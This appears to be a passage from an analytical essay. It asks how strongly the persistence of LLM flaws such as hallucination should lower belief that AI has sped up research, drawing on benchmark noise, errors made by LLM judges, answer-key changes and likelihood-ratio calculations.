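Chance limits how small a difference a test can detect. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the standard formula √(p(1−p)/N) for the typical error in a score, where p is the share of right or wrong answers and N is the number of questions. With 1,000 questions and an error rate of 11.7%, the typical error is 1.0 point. The 4.5-point gap between the old pace and the full 1.9 is much larger than that, but the 1.6-point gap between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. With 6,000 questions, as in AA-Omniscience, the typical error drops to 0.4 points, and the test can detect even the smaller gap.

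This error comes partly from which questions the test happens to contain and partly from how the model happens to answer them on a given run. Asking old and new models the same questions reduces the first source of error, and averaging several runs reduces the second. On HumanEval, a coding test with only 164 questions, two models have to differ by about 11 points before an ordinary comparison is convincing. According to Wang, doing both can reduce this to between 2 and 4 points.

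Repeated runs alone can make a test look more precise than it is. Jackson and colleagues justified running AA-Omniscience only once per model by repeating it ten times for a few models and finding a standard deviation below 0.005. The 0.005 must be a fraction, equal to half a point on their scale from −100 to 100, because a single answer changes the score by more than 0.005 points. But repeating the same questions doesn't measure how much the score would change with different ones.

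Graders add errors that extra questions do not remove. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examined tests in which one language model judges another's answers. In two applications, on safety and political ideology, the usual error estimates were 53% to 70% too small. In the safety test, the choice of judge was the largest source of uncertainty. With underestimates of that size, a typical error estimated at 1.0 point would be 2.1 to 3.3 points after correction.

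That is probably too pessimistic for short factual questions, which leave a judge less room for interpretation than the question of whether a reply is safe. Part of the error also cancels out if the same judge grades both the old and new models.

The answer key can matter as much as the judge. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cleaned up OpenAI's SimpleQA test and tracked Gemini 2.5 Pro's score during the cleanup. Accepting a range of values for numerical answers raised the score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. That 1.9-point gain is larger than the 1.6 points separating the old pace from a pace of which 30% gets through.

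Haas and colleagues also favored questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. This makes the test harder, but it puts those three models at a disadvantage, so a chart that began with them would exaggerate how much later models had improved.

Suppose the measured error rate in December 2026 is exactly 11.7%, as the old pace predicts. If another claim predicts a rate d points lower, and the typical error is s points, the likelihood ratio for that claim relative to the old pace is e^(−d²/2s²).

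| Typical error | Belief in a pace of 1.9, if all of it should reach the flaw | Belief in a pace of 1.9, if 30% of the extra speed should reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | below 1% | 22% |
| 3 points | 25% | 47% |

An error rate measured with a precise test nearly rules out one version of the claim, while knowing only that the flaw remains lowered belief to just 45%. Even the noisy test gives more evidence about that version than the flaw's persistence does, but it gives almost no evidence about the version in which 30% of the extra speed gets through.

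These results assume that we know how fast errors were falling before. If they had been halving every 30 months instead of every 18, a pace 1.9 times as fast would leave an error rate of 10.8%, close to the 11.7% that now counts as evidence against such a speedup. For real tests, not knowing the earlier pace is a bigger problem than chance, because AA-Omniscience has no results from before November 2025. An evaluator could estimate that pace by running the test on older models that are still available.

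### Several flaws together

Hallucination is only one of many old flaws, and how far the others should change the forecast depends on whether they are independent. If five independent flaws each have a likelihood ratio of 0.81, their combined ratio is 0.81⁵, or 0.35, and belief falls to 26%. But flaws in language models are rarely independent. A model may invent citations, get biographies wrong and misreport its own experiments, all because it guesses when it should abstain. If one missing idea would fix all five flaws, the persistence of all five is no stronger evidence than the persistence of one, and belief should stay at 45%.

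Flaws can also persist despite faster research for a shared reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance that developers are putting all of their extra speed into coding and mathematics, and none into fixing the listed flaws. If they are, the flaws' persistence has a ratio of 1, however many flaws there are. If some of the extra speed does go into fixing them, each independent flaw has a ratio of 0.81, as before.

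| Flaws on the list | Correct belief | Belief if someone multiplies the single-flaw ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 48% |
| 5 | 40% | 38% |
| 20 | 34% | 12% |

The correct figure can never fall below 33%, however many flaws remain unfixed, because developers may be working on something else. Multiplying across 20 flaws misses this limit and makes the evidence look overwhelming. Messing's result about judges is similar, because lengthening a test does not average out an error that affects every question.

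Questions within one test can also depend on each other. The original SimpleQA had 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded, and a model that knows one such date may well know others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for related questions, so that such a group counts as less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Someone listing AI's flaws could similarly group those with a common cause and count each group once.

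A fair list also has to include flaws that developers have fixed. With λ at 0.2, the chance of a fix within 14 months is 21% at the old pace and 36% at 1.9 times that pace. One fix has a likelihood ratio of 1.72 in favour of acceleration, enough to raise belief from 50% to 63%. Between two and three unfixed flaws would cancel that out. On a list of five independent flaws, we would expect about one fix at the old pace and just under two at the faster one, so even a perfectly chosen list of five can't settle whether research has accelerated.

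### Acceleration that has not started yet

The result is different for a claim about the future. If someone predicts that AI will double the pace of research from 2028, the extra research done by December 2026 is zero, so the likelihood ratio is e^0, or 1. Flaws that remain unfixed today are equally probable whether the prediction is right or wrong.

Davidson's report similarly starts counting failures in 1956, when serious work on AI began, because failure to build AGI before anyone was trying is very weak evidence about the chance of success afterwards. A forecaster who expects AI to take over most research in 2028 can restart the count that year for the same reason. But nobody can ever test the forecast if its starting date keeps moving.

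Today's flaws still affect a forecast indirectly, by changing the estimated chance that AI has already sped up research. Suppose the chance of a large acceleration by 2029 is 80% if research is already faster and 50% if it isn't. Someone who sees a 50% chance that research is already faster would put the chance of a large acceleration by 2029 at 65%. If unfixed hallucination lowers that 50% to 45%, the forecast falls to 63.5%.

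Flaws that block automation have a larger effect on a forecast. If AI cannot run research projects by itself until it stops inventing results, full automation by the end of 2028 requires a fix within two years. With λ at 0.2, the chance of a fix in that time is 33% at the old pace and 53% at 1.9 times that pace. This may be a sceptic's best reason to bring up hallucination when discussing the near future, but it concerns how much work remains, and it holds even if research has already doubled in speed.

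The same flaws will also become better evidence with time. If the claimed pace of 1.9 continues and hallucination is still unfixed at the end of 2028, the probability of the acceleration under the first model will fall from 45% now to 36%.

### Common mistakes

Sceptics often count from too early a date. Someone who writes that four years of supposedly accelerated research have failed to fix hallucination is counting from ChatGPT's release, but the acceleration reported by METR began in late 2025. The formula lowers belief to 33% if the period is four years, compared with 45% if it is 14 months.

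Another mistake is to argue both that hallucination is built into language models and that faster research would have removed it by now. If the first claim is true, λ is close to zero and the second is false. The contradiction is easy to miss when the two claims are several paragraphs apart.

A sceptic who gives no error rate is hard to prove wrong, so it helps to ask which rate, on which test, would have changed the sceptic's mind.

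Believers most often go wrong by using the largest multiplier they can find, such as Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code. Hallucination then becomes strong evidence against their own position, because under the first model it would lower belief in an eightfold pace of progress to 16%. The sign of this mistake is that they don't say what the multiplier multiplies.

Epoch AI linked one acceleration in AI progress to step-by-step reasoning, with models that reason this way improving two to three times as fast as others. People who believe AI is speeding up research may also forget this example and credit AI with every acceleration. They should therefore say which other causes they have considered and why those causes are not enough to explain the acceleration.

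Showing that the pace has doubled also falls well short of showing that it will keep doubling. Mowshowitz reads METR's findings as showing "no clear bottlenecks in the way" of full self-improvement, but allows that some could still appear or that the estimates could be wrong. People who repeat the forecast tend to drop those reservations. A single estimate of the pace cannot show whether it is still rising, so a forecast of continued doubling needs at least a second measurement.

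Finally, someone who believes AI is accelerating research can always explain a surviving flaw by saying that little of the extra speed reached work on it. That may be true, but the same assumption has to apply to forecasts. Someone who explains why hallucination persists by assuming that 30% of the extra speed reached work on it should also use 30% when predicting how soon it will end. With λ at 0.2, the chance of a fix within two years is then 40%, compared with 53% if all of the extra speed reached that work.
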